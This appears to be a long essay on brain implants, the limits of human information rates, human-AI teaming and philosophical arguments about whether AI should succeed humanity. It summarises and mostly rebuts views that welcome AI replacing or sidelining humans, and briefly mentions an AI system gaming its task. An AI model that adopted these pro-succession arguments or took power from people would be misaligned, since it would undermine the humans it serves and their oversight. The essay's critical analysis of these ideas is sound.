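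Researchers measure cursor control in *bits per second*. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so somebody who correctly picks one of 1,024 squares every second transmits 10 bits a second. Mistakes reduce the score. In a 2017 Stanford study, three participants reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's first participant, Noland Arbaugh, received his implant in January 2024. On the 133rd day after surgery, he reached 9.51 with only about 15% of his electrodes active, because many had come loose (ElonX, *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*). Another participant reached 11.32 in 2026. An able-bodied person using a mouse averages 8 to 10, according to Tesla Mag.

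Chip's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) warns that the record comes from the company's own publication and that laboratories use different tasks and formulas. The drop in calibration time may be more useful in daily life. Recorded signals drift, so Neuralink's participants used to spend about ten minutes a day retraining the decoder. After the company trained its software on 50,000 hours of recordings, some needed only ten minutes a week.

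### Neuralink and Merge Labs

Neuralink had 12 participants in September 2025, 21 in January 2026 and more than 30 by November. That is fast growth for brain surgery but far from the "high-volume production" that Musk had planned for 2026 (Newsmax, *Musk*, 2025). In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin a *pivotal trial* in people with ALS. Pivotal trials are late-stage studies meant to support an application for approval, and Neuralink lists this one as open for recruitment. Silverman points out in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that permission to begin the trial is not approval of the implant, which remains experimental.

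Neuralink has also connected an implant to AI. In October 2026 its engineers spent 72 hours at the home of a man with ALS who had lost his speech. They built a prototype that let him give Grok, the chatbot from Musk's AI company, a task to carry out on his computer by thinking "Hey Neuralink" followed by the task. They also enabled him to phone his wife using a synthetic voice. Chip's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that only one participant had tried these features and that the company had published no detailed figures on their speed or reliability.

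The trials so far involve people whose disabilities are severe enough to justify the risks of brain surgery, so they don't show how a healthy person would benefit. Neuralink hopes to implant its device in a healthy person by 2030, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Neuralink Plans Speech Trial, Nonmedical Brain Implant* (2025).

Merge Labs, a company associated with Altman, wants to avoid putting implants in brain tissue. In January 2026 it announced about $250 million in funding from OpenAI and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". Hypebeast's *OpenAI Leads $252 Million USD Bet on Sam Altman's Merge Labs* reports that the company plans to use molecules instead of electrodes to interact with neurons, and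 ultrasound to carry the data. The company expects the work to take decades and will start with medical uses. These announcements describe a research programme and provide no evidence yet about what the method can do.

Other researchers have decoded typing from brain activity without surgery. Meta trained a system on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, each of whom spent ten hours typing in a scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields. The system could eventually help people who can't type, but the volunteers could already write the same sentences with a keyboard.

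### How fast can a person communicate?

Musk expects implants to become much faster. In 2024 he forecast 100 bits a second, then 1,000, and perhaps a million within five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. In an October 2026 post reproduced in El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026), he wrote that output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". Output at these rates would require a person to have that much information to send.

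In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated that human behaviour carries only about 10 bits a second. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains what they measured: how much uncertainty about the outcome of a task a person removes each second. For typing, the calculation is:

information rate = characters per second × bits per character

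An excellent typist types 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second at five characters a word. English text carries only about one bit per character, because most letters are easy to guess from the ones before them (after "q" there is almost always a "u"), so the typist conveys about 10 bits a second. If all 26 letters and the space were equally likely, each character would carry about 4.75 bits, and typing at the same speed would convey nearly 48 bits a second. But typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, which suggests that their fingers aren't the only limit.

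Hitting a key harder does not count, because the text stays the same. The many small muscle movements used to reach the key don't count either. Zheng and Meister found similar rates in many other activities, although they estimated that the senses take in about a billion bits a second.

The exact rate for speech depends on how much of it we count as predictable. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites research finding that speech conveys about 39 bits a second across 17 languages. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) found only about 13 bits a second in English conversation, because it allowed for how well a listener can guess the next word from context. Both estimates are in the tens of bits a second rather than thousands. Neuralink's 75 words a minute comes to about six bits a second by the typing calculation.

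*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who object that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for unconscious control of movement. They argue that movement involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system and carries most of a person's information. Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has an interest in the answer, estimates that coordinating the joints alone takes 465 bits a second.

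This is a good objection to the claim that people as a whole run at 10 bits a second. The higher figure matters to an engineer who wants to build an artificial arm that moves as naturally as a real one. It matters less for merging with AI, because people who hope to keep up with a superintelligence want to exchange ideas and decisions with it, and these come from deliberate thought. A tennis player's arm may handle a lot of information during a serve, but she can't use that capacity for deliberate thought.

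### Would a faster connection remove the bottleneck?

An implant helps most when someone's body is slower than their thinking. A man who can only spell out words by blinking may know what he wants to say long before he finishes spelling it out. A fast typist sometimes has to wait for her fingers too, but she spends much of her time deciding what to write. If she thinks about a question for ten minutes and types her answer in one, an instantaneous connection saves her one minute in eleven.

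The cursor results fit this explanation. Neuralink's implants bypass the hand, yet the best participants score only slightly above the range for people using a mouse. The best score rose by 19% between Arbaugh's result in 2024 and the 2026 record, and a megabit a second would be about 88,000 times higher than that record. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the decoders are imperfect and a task designed for a mouse may not suit a brain. As implants improve, scores on tasks that require people to choose should soon go far beyond 10 bits a second if the equipment is the main limit, but level off if choosing is.

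Jiang leaves open the possibility that people have a faster internal stream of plans or meanings that speech and typing cannot express. Existing estimates could not have detected such a stream because they come from people using their natural bodies. Musk's forecast requires something like it to exist, but nobody has measured one.

More electrodes could record more brain activity. Paradromics' *Think Fast* claims that its device transfers more than 200 bits a second, over 20 times the first results from Neuralink's implant. The company got this figure by playing sounds to sheep and working out from their brain activity which sounds they had heard. This shows that the device can extract a lot of information, but the sheep were not trying to communicate. A person's brain also contains words they have considered and rejected, so people will want an implant to wait for their approval before it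 sends anything, and approval takes time. Jiang therefore expects better implants to bring real gains at first and diminishing returns later.

Sending information into the brain raises the same problem. The eyes already deliver about ten million bits a second to the brain, but a reader who sees a whole page of a physics paper at a glance may need an hour to understand it. Sending the page straight to the brain would not obviously shorten that hour. Physical skills would be even harder to transmit. Jiang points out that a pattern copied from a pianist's brain would have to match the recipient's hands, muscles and senses.

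A low rate does not make people powerless, however. A general can move an army with a dozen words because many other people know what to do when they hear them. Similarly, the man using the Grok prototype thinks of a short command and the AI does the rest. The AI would do the same for anyone who spoke or typed that command. The implant therefore gives him access to the AI's abilities, which is its purpose for someone who can't speak or move, but it doesn't add those abilities to his own.

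### Adding intelligence

None of the communication trials above tested whether an implant made participants more intelligent. The closest evidence comes from experiments on memory. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues reported that eight epilepsy patients did about a third better on a short-term memory test when electrodes stimulated the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. The stimulation patterns were based on each patient's own brain activity during successful attempts. The study was small, and its participants already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. It does not show that healthy people would benefit or that the method could improve reasoning.

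Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, gives a theoretical reason why attaching more computing power may not be enough. He assumes that any processing that determines whether a person has really consented to a decision must happen in the person's brain. On this assumption, the amount a person can consent to stays limited however powerful the machine becomes, because the brain can handle only so much information from it. For example, if an AI system prepared a thousand contracts a minute for someone to approve, they could read one carefully or approve them all without reading them.

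The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption, which one could reject. A person might set a general policy and let the machine apply it, as company directors do with their staff. But this is ordinary delegation, which doesn't require an implant. Kitamura himself proposes adding brain tissue grown from stem cells. His model also assumes that this tissue can be expanded without limit, which he hasn't tested.

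### People and AI as a team

Researchers can test without implants whether a person working with AI does better than the AI alone. If the pair does no better, a faster connection between them seems unlikely to help.

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone of MIT published a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier research, covering 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, teams of people and AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two was better alone. They scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people without AI, so a company that only checks whether AI helps its staff may not notice that the AI would have done better without them.

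The losses came mainly from decision-making tasks. Teams did significantly better on tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text, with a small average gain over the better partner. But only about a tenth of the results concerned such tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to rule out zero.

It also mattered whether people or the AI did better alone. When people classified photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone, the AI was right 73% of the time, and together they reached 90%. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The bird experts seem to have known when to trust the AI and when to trust themselves, while the people judging reviews overruled it too often when it was right. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so they are weak evidence of how people would work with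 the latest systems. But as AI improves, it outperforms people working alone on more tasks, as it did with the hotel reviews.

In chess, the benefit of pairing people with computers faded over about two decades. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In 2005 two American amateurs using three computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, beating grandmasters who also had programs. The amateurs were better at deciding which program to consult and which positions to explore. Since then, programs have improved so much that people have little to add. In correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days to think, nearly all games at the top level end in draws.

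People stopped adding value to these teams because their judgement no longer improved on the computer's, not because they were slow with the mouse. An implant would have let a grandmaster overrule the program sooner, but it would not have improved the grandmaster's judgement.

Recent results in programming and mathematics are more mixed. In a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. AI tools have improved a great deal since, so the 19% is out of date, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge whether working with AI is helping them. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is probably the best recent evidence for human-AI teams, since Alpöge chose the approach and Claude worked out much of the rest. Alpöge had no implant, and typing his main contribution, an idea that drew on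 years of training, perhaps took him only a few minutes.

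## Ethical arguments for welcoming AI successors

If implants can't make people as capable as AI, humans could try to stay in charge of it, live beside it, or let it replace them. Successionists think replacement could be the best thing humans ever do, though most people regard it as a disaster. Some successionists have helped build the technology that might make it possible.

### Cosmists, Terrans and Cyborgists

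In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis predicted that the dispute would cause a war. His word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", means a machine vastly more intelligent than any human. *Cosmists* want to build artilects even though artilects might exterminate humanity, because they think creating godlike beings matters more than the survival of one species on one planet. *Terrans* want to ban artilects because they refuse to take that risk. *Cyborgists* hope to avoid the choice by adding artificial components to their own brains until they become artilects themselves.

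De Garis expected the Cosmists and Terrans to fight a war late in this century that would kill billions of people. He doubted that the Cyborgists could keep the peace, because Terrans would see a person whose brain was mostly machine as an artilect in disguise. He leaned towards the Cosmists, though the war he predicted horrified him.

The war is speculative, but the division is useful because it shows that a Cosmist has to defend two claims. The first is that artilects would be worth having, and the second is that their builders may risk everyone else's life to create them. Most successionist arguments address only the first.

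### From "it will happen" to "we should welcome it"

Richard Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards by trial and error. He won the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. In Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from 2025, he gave this argument:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
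2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.

His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted every step. The first premise is true but doesn't make the outcome inevitable. There was no world government in 1987, yet countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Giving up superintelligence would be possible but much harder, because the chemicals had cheap substitutes and a country without advanced AI might lose money and military power. Some of the people building AI also doubt that the outcome is fixed. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, urged the industry to rethink the assumption that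 superintelligence is inevitable and rejected a "handover" of society to AI, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

The fourth premise fails for small differences in intelligence, since physicists do not usually rule countries. It is more convincing for differences as large as the one between humans and chimpanzees.

Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion is only a forecast, and people can regret what they forecast. Everyone now alive will die, but doctors still have good reason to treat them. Sutton recognises this. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and he gave separate reasons for feeling positive about it. One is that people have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, so building one would be a triumph of that effort. Another is that it would begin a new stage in the history of the universe. Stars formed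 from dust, planets formed around stars, and life arose and spread by copying itself. Now living things are designing intelligent beings that can design others.

Later stages of this history need not be better than earlier ones. The stars will eventually burn out, and nobody thinks the cold universe that follows will be an improvement. Sutton asked his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe". The philosopher Henry Sidgwick used that phrase in the nineteenth century for the idea that one person's good matters no more than another's, which is not a reason to prefer whatever is newest or most complex. Sutton's contrast between copying and designing is also less sharp than he suggests. He said that we understand how designed intelligence works, but developers train today's AI systems rather than designing them part by part, and they often can't explain what a system has learned.

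The movement called *effective accelerationism*, or e/acc, appeals to physics more directly. According to *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Beff Jezos and bayeslord, 2022), it aims to follow the "will of the universe", by which Beff means a thermodynamic tendency towards larger and smarter civilisations that are better at finding free energy (energy available to do work) and turning it into "utility". The movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for life and intelligence. Beff Jezos is a pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who now runs a company that designs AI hardware. He adds in another passage of the manifesto that consciousness will have to move to non-biological forms to reach the stars. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* quotes this passage.

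Physics alone cannot support a moral conclusion. A forest fire uses up free energy far faster than the deer it kills, but that does not make the fire good. Verdon's argument sounds more plausible only because the word "utility" is ambiguous. If it means welfare, Verdon needs to show that energy-hungry civilisations have happy members, and thermodynamics gives no reason to expect that. If it means whatever such civilisations produce, it is unclear why we should want more of it.

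Bostrom gave reasons to expect the opposite in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined a future in which minds run as software, copy themselves and compete for resources. Minds that spend time on music, jokes and friendship would compete with minds that only work. The minds with pleasant lives could become a tiny minority even if nobody attacked them. If the two groups start out equal, and the workers increase by 20% a year and the others by 18%, the workers will outnumber the others by more than five to one after a century and by about 4,500 to one after five centuries.

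In a second scenario, the minds hand over their mental functions one at a time to specialised programs that do them more cheaply, perhaps starting with arithmetic, then planning, and eventually everything else. If consciousness depends on having those functions together in one mind, nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth the programs produced.

Evolution has produced music and friendship, but that doesn't guarantee it will preserve them. Bostrom argued that they may have spread because they served a purpose, such as showing a potential mate that the singer was healthy and clever. Software minds could prove their abilities by letting others inspect or test them, which would be easier than learning to sing. His scenarios are speculative, and nobody can estimate how likely they are, but they are enough to refute the assumption that whatever wins a competition deserves to win.

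Bostrom thought that only a single world authority, or *singleton*, could steer such competition for long. This is a problem for Sutton, whose first premise is that no such authority exists. The lack of coordination that makes succession hard to prevent would also make it hard to ensure that the successors' lives are worth living.

Sutton told Patel that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, because people who want different futures will come into conflict. He also agreed that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. That condition is attractive but hard to reconcile with his argument that succession is inevitable. If it is inevitable, it will happen whether or not people agree to it, so their agreement can't be what makes it acceptable.

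### Better lives in our place

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), does not rely on inevitability. He argues that replacing ourselves would be good because the successors would be better off than humans:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we wish, including consciousness.
2. We could give them much better lives than ours, since they need not age, fall ill or be cruel to one another.
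3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make future generations much better off, we should make it, even if different beings come to exist as a result.
4. The Earth's resources are finite, and artificial beings could use them to produce more well-being than humans can.
5. So, once this becomes possible, we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

Shiller rules out force and suicide. People might have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each human generation might be much smaller than the one before, until no humans were left. He would not bar anyone from having children, and he leaves open whether refusing to be replaced would be wrong. He claims only that stepping aside would be "the good and decent thing" for the species to do.

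Shiller supports the third premise, the argument's main moral claim, with the example of global warming. Suppose that a country keeps burning coal to save money. This changes which couples meet and when they conceive, so the people who later suffer from the heat would not have existed otherwise. If their lives are still worth living, the decision has made none of them worse off. Most people still think the decision is wrong, which suggests that we should compare the well-being of the different groups of people who might exist. Shiller then argues that if we shouldn't choose the worse-off group for a small benefit to ourselves, we should choose the better-off group when doing so requires only a small sacrifice.

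This reasoning is hard to fault, but the condition "costs us little" limits it severely. Going without children and grandchildren is a large sacrifice for someone who wants them. Shiller replies that the last humans need not be lonely, because they would have their artificial progeny for company. That might satisfy some people. For the rest, the sacrifice is still large, so the third premise doesn't apply and the argument gives them no reason to accept extinction.

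He also answers the objection that a perfect life would be shallow because people value overcoming difficulties. If some difficulty is good, he says, we can design it into artificial lives, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly the right amount. Nobody teaches their children to handle money badly so that they will value solvency more later. This is a good reply, but it is less clear that we would do better to build new beings than to improve ourselves. Shiller thinks building new beings would be easier because human bodies and minds are so hard to modify, and that even improved humans would need farmland and space. He may be right about the farmland, but the second premise assumes that designers can leave out vices at will. The AI system that put a bucket over its head instead of watering tomatoes suggests that this is difficult too. As the orthogonality thesis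 implies, making the beings more intelligent would not solve the problem.

### Would anyone be there to enjoy it?

The welfare argument fails if the successors are not conscious, because human happiness would end and nothing would replace it. Even conscious successors could be miserable, so consciousness alone isn't enough.

Shiller assumes that we can create conscious minds and defends this only briefly. He argues that if engineers can copy what neurons do, they should be able to build artificial creatures that act as we do. When animals behave like us because of similar brain processes, we conclude that they have similar experiences, and he thinks there would be considerable pressure to conclude the same about machines.

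The comparison with animals is good for a machine that works like a brain, but much weaker for a chatbot trained on human writing, because the chatbot could be copying human descriptions of pain, which a yelping dog cannot do. Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether we could ever know that a machine was conscious. He also allows readers to treat his argument as a *reductio*, which shows that at least one of its assumptions must be false because the conclusion is unacceptable.

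A determined successionist could answer that we should choose whatever has the highest expected total well-being. Suppose that artificial beings, if conscious, would have fifty times as much total well-being as humans could get from the same resources. On this view, we should replace humanity as soon as the chance that the beings are conscious exceeds 2%. At a chance of 3%, this would mean accepting a 97% risk of a world with no one in it. Most people would take that as a reason to reject the calculation.

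But even someone who accepts the calculation has a reason to wait. If the future lasts a million years, a century's delay uses up only 0.01% of it, whereas extinction is permanent. Waiting would be worthwhile if research during that century had even a modest chance of settling whether the machines were conscious, unless the delay were likely to destroy the opportunity.

### Are people replaceable?

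Critics often complain that utilitarianism treats people as containers for happiness, so that losing one person does not matter if an equally happy one takes their place. Shiller avoids the worst form of this objection because his proposal harms nobody who is already alive. But he still treats the future as something to fill with well-being as efficiently as possible, no matter who benefits.

The inhabitants of an imaginary island have decent lives, which they would rate at six out of ten. Their children will have similar lives because of an untreatable inherited condition. If the islanders stopped having children, families from the mainland would move in, and those families' children would have lives of nine out of ten. The reasoning that favours artificial successors implies that the good and decent thing would be for the islanders to die out. Most people would reject this conclusion, even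 if nobody pressured the islanders.

Shiller might call that reaction a bias, just as he compares attachment to our own species to biases in favour of one's sex or race. But somebody with no connection to the island can have the same reaction, so attachment to one's own group can't fully explain it. Perhaps a community's wish to continue carries some weight, or perhaps people aren't obliged to make room for happier strangers. The example doesn't prove either claim, but it shifts the burden of proof back to the successionist.

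The case for human extinction is also weaker than the case for creating artificial beings. When Shiller considers the value of diversity, he allows that a token number of humans could live on in small communities. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom quantified how much well-being such a compromise would sacrifice. If digital minds turned resources into well-being far more efficiently than people do, giving them 99.99% of resources would achieve about 99.99% of the possible well-being. The remaining 0.01% of resources could make every human rich, because an advanced economy might be many thousands of times larger than today's. So a person could accept most of Shiller's premises and conclude only that AI should get the larger share.

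### Is preferring humans a prejudice?

At a birthday party in California's wine country, Elon Musk reportedly told Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, that he feared machines might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page asked why that would matter if the machines were conscious, and when Musk defended humanity, Page called him a speciesist. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. The physicist Max Tegmark, who was there, describes the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017), and Walter Isaacson tells a similar story in his 2023 biography of Musk. Isaacson dates it to 2013, while The New York Times put it in 2015. Neither Tegmark's account nor Isaacson's comes from Page, who may have had a more careful position than the story suggests.

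The charge is that wanting the future to belong to humans rather than to conscious machines is a prejudice, because a being's species should not by itself affect how much its interests count, and a conscious machine would have interests of the same kinds as ours.

The first two parts are plausible, but they support equal concern for humans and machines, not the replacement of one by the other. The philosopher Peter Singer, who made speciesism a familiar accusation with *Animal Liberation* (1975), argued for equal consideration of interests. He concluded that people should stop causing animals great suffering for minor benefits, not that they should give animals their homes. Similarly, a man who overcomes his racism acquires a duty to treat his neighbours fairly, but he doesn't have to move out and let them have his house.

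Page's point that machine consciousness could be as valuable as ours supports successionism even less. If two things are equally valuable, exchanging one for the other gains nothing, and replacing humanity would frustrate billions of people's hopes to go on living or to have descendants.

Rejecting speciesism has serious consequences for how people may treat AI. At a 2023 conference in Toronto, which Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton argued that keeping powerful AI systems as mere slaves would be unethical, and that some of them might be more like citizens than tools. He made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. His case is strong if the systems are conscious and have aims of their own. But it is a case for coexistence, which Sutton himself compared to the way people with different goals live together.

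At the same event, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google said that the historical record has virtually no examples of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. This is too optimistic, since the first settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction without intending to wipe it out. Sharing citizenship with AIs would protect humans only if humans kept enough power to enforce their side of the arrangement.

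Equal concern could also lead to replacement in another way. Software is easy to copy, so if AI systems were conscious, a company could make them outnumber humans overnight. If there were a trillion conscious copies, each with interests as important as a person's, they would outweigh eight billion humans by 125 to one in any simple total. An opponent of speciesism who adds up interests in this way will end up close to Shiller's conclusion. But rejecting speciesism is also compatible with thinking that each existing being has a claim not to be pushed aside, which does not lead to that conclusion.

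### Mind children

Moravec described AI successors as humanity's children. In *Mind Children* he foresaw a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", and he did not mean it as a warning. He later wrote in *Robot* (1999) that we should give these children every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He hoped they would support us through a comfortable retirement, at least for a while.

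The argument is that good parents hope their children will surpass and outlive them, and that AI systems will be our children in the sense that matters, so we should be glad to see them inherit the world. Moravec counted machines with no human genes as our children because he thought culture had replaced genes as the main way humanity passes itself on. This claim is more plausible now than when he made it in 1988, because a system trained on most of what people have written inherits more of our culture than any one human child could.

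Still, ordinary children do not cause their parents' deaths. Parents grow old whether or not they have children, and they raise a family partly so that something of them goes on. Humanity has no such fixed lifespan, so stepping aside would cause the loss that having successors is supposed to make up for. We also already have human heirs, and leaving everything to AI would neglect them, just as a mother would neglect her six-year-old daughter by giving everything to a brilliant robot.

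Only a few companies build AI, so most people aren't its parents. A couple's pride in their own child doesn't give them the right to deprive their neighbours' children. Parents also spend years living with a child whose basic emotions are much like their own, which gives them some idea of what kind of adult to expect. Developers have much less basis for predicting what an AI will become.

Sutton suggested that we could regard AI systems as offspring and celebrate their achievements. Patel replied that kinship would not be enough, since nobody would be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our human descendants. He thought developers should treat AI roughly as parents treat children, giving it good values such as honesty without trying to plan its whole life. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but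 said this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education.

Sutton also said that we can choose whether to see AI as part of humanity or as something alien and horrifying. If so, AI's descent from us can't be a reason to welcome it, because we could just as reasonably decline to call it our child. Whether to welcome AI successors depends on their character, which we can't learn by calling them our children.

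### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who founded the AI research firm Emerj, defines a *worthy successor* as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that you would gladly have it, rather than humanity, control the government and determine the future of life. The definition concerns who is in charge, so a worthy successor could sideline humans without replacing them.

Faggella's two main conditions are that the successor be conscious and that it have *autopoiesis*. In biology, the term means a living system's ability to produce and maintain itself, but he uses it more broadly for the ability to keep developing new powers and new forms of value. He compares humanity to a torch and life to the flame it carries, and he thinks humanity may die out as long as it has passed the flame to a successor.

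The first condition would exclude Bostrom's world of unconscious programs. The second is harder to defend, because endless development isn't always good. A regime that kept inventing new forms of torture would be developing new powers. Faggella could answer that only valuable powers count, but then his definition depends on an account of value, and people would have to agree on one before they could recognise a worthy successor. They would also need a test for consciousness, which scientists still lack.

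These conditions make his position more cautious in practice than that of most Cosmists. If nobody can yet say whether a machine meets them, a company that races to build superintelligence risks losing not only humanity but also the value that a successor is meant to carry on. Faggella therefore wants countries to coordinate to avoid rushing to create an unworthy successor. A Terran could support that policy today, but would disagree with him once somebody claimed to have built a worthy one.

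### Musk and the biological bootloader

Musk, whom Page had accused of favouring his own species, now sometimes sounds closer to Page. In August 2014 he wrote on Twitter, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this was unfortunately becoming more likely. A *bootloader* is the small program that loads the main system when a computer is switched on. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* explains that the computer doesn't necessarily delete the bootloader afterwards, but the bootloader has no more work to do. Taken literally, the comparison suggests that humans will be sidelined rather than replaced.

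Musk repeated the idea in April 2025 without saying that he hoped it was false, and The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) attributes a similar remark to him in early 2026. By October 2026 he had given the idea a more positive meaning. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports him saying that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still warned about AI's risks.

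One reading is that Musk has become a successionist. Earlier in 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had already come close to this reading in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, which concluded that Musk did not seem very concerned about whether humans survive and would be content as long as the AI systems were conscious and intelligent. A second reading is that Musk is resigned to something he can't prevent. He told The Economist in July that it was hard to imagine a chimpanzee being in charge of humans, and he put the chance of AI contributing to human extinction at 10 to 20%, according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us*. He added that he could go from exhilaration to terror about AI within a day.

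Musk's later statements favour coexistence. Gândul's *Elon Musk, teorii uluitoare despre extratereștri, roboți și Dumnezeu* (2026) reported that on 1 December he said he wanted a future in which both humanity and AI flourish. This doesn't refute Mowshowitz, because a person can hope that humans flourish and still count it a success if only the machines do. Musk's words support attributing that view to him, but not the stronger claim that he wants humans gone.

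Arena Magazine gives the bootloader metaphor a more hopeful reading, noting that people have often acted as bootloaders for others, as the immigrants who arrived at Ellis Island did. That kind of sacrifice can be admirable, but the immigrants chose to make the journey, and many made it for children who would remember them.

Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026) reports an interview broadcast on 20 October in which Musk said that humans could not expect to control a superintelligence and that it might treat them like chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He wants developers to build in a love of truth and a curiosity about everything in the universe, so that AI will regard human civilisation as worth preserving. Curiosity seems a poor safeguard, because scientists who were curious about chimpanzees infected them with hepatitis in experiments for decades, and a merely curious AI would need to keep only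 a sample of humans.

In the same interview he defended his own part in building AI. He said that no individual can stop the race, so people can only watch or join in, and those who join may at least be able to influence its direction. This argument could justify what one company does if it really is safer than its rivals. But every rival can make the same argument, and the more of them act on it, the harder the race becomes to stop.

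## Ethical arguments for keeping humans

Almost everyone agrees that it would be terrible if AI killed us all. They disagree about why, and the reason matters because AI could replace humans without killing anyone, as in Shiller's proposal. Someone who objects only to the deaths has no reason to object if people stop having children and AI takes their place.

### Three views of extinction

In a 2025 paper on extinction by superintelligence, the philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of *going extinct*, which may involve pain and early death, from the state of *being extinct*, in which no humans exist. Torres sorts opinions into three groups.

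On *equivalence views*, extinction is exactly as bad as the process that leads to it. If the process harms nobody, extinction isn't bad, because no one is left to suffer from it. On *further-loss views*, being extinct is also bad, because of everything that disappears or never comes to exist. On *pro-extinctionist views*, being extinct would be better than continuing. Some defenders of these last views think life contains too much suffering, and others think the rest of nature would be better off without us. Most of them still condemn killing people.

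Suppose a superintelligence kills everyone within a week. Or suppose it persuades everyone, by honest argument, not to have children. People then live long, good lives, and the last one dies about 120 years later. In both cases, assume nothing of value takes humanity's place.

| View | AI kills everyone | Everyone lives out a good life, but no children follow |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | Terrible, because of the suffering and early deaths | Not bad |
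| Further-loss | Terrible, and worse than the deaths alone | Still very bad |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible while it happens, but the world afterwards is an improvement | Better than continuing |

All three condemn the killing, but they disagree about the childless world. Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes", though he saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy. The philosopher Jan Narveson thought there would be nothing bad about a childless world if everyone chose freely.

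Some further-loss views imply that the childless world is almost as bad as the murder of everyone, which is hard to believe. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years at a stable population. If each missing life counts as much as each death, the childless world is about 99.998% as bad as the murders. Other further-loss views avoid this problem because they don't depend on the number of lives lost. On these views, the loss is the end of art and science, or of the only beings that we know of that can act for moral reasons, but it is unclear how to weigh such losses against deaths.

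Equivalence views have trouble with a different case, in which AI kills everyone instantly and without warning. Nobody suffers, so defenders of these views have to say that death itself harms the person who dies. Most people believe this, but the ancient philosopher Epicurus denied it.

Torres does not hold the pro-extinctionist view, but cites figures in support of it, such as 25,000 deaths a day from hunger and related illnesses, and 280 million people with depression. These are good reasons to feed people and treat depression, but they leave out everything that makes life worth living. Bakewell, in *Posthumanism, Transhumanism, and What it Actually Means to Be “Human”*, sees "an old-fashioned sense of sin" in groups such as the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, which wants people to stop having children for the Earth's sake. She may be right about the motive, but a bad motive doesn't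 refute an argument. The environmental argument gives little support to AI successors, though, since a planet covered in data centres would be bad for wildlife.

A case for keeping humans needs reasons that apply to humans in particular, because neither equivalence views nor further-loss views reliably rule out replacement. On equivalence views, replacement is wrong only if the methods are harmful. Further-loss views may even favour replacement if AI would supply what we would otherwise lose. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill use "human" to include non-biological descendants with at least comparable moral status. By that definition, conscious AI descendants could replace every member of our species without causing human extinction, so someone could oppose human extinction and still support replacement.

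### Loyalty to our own kind

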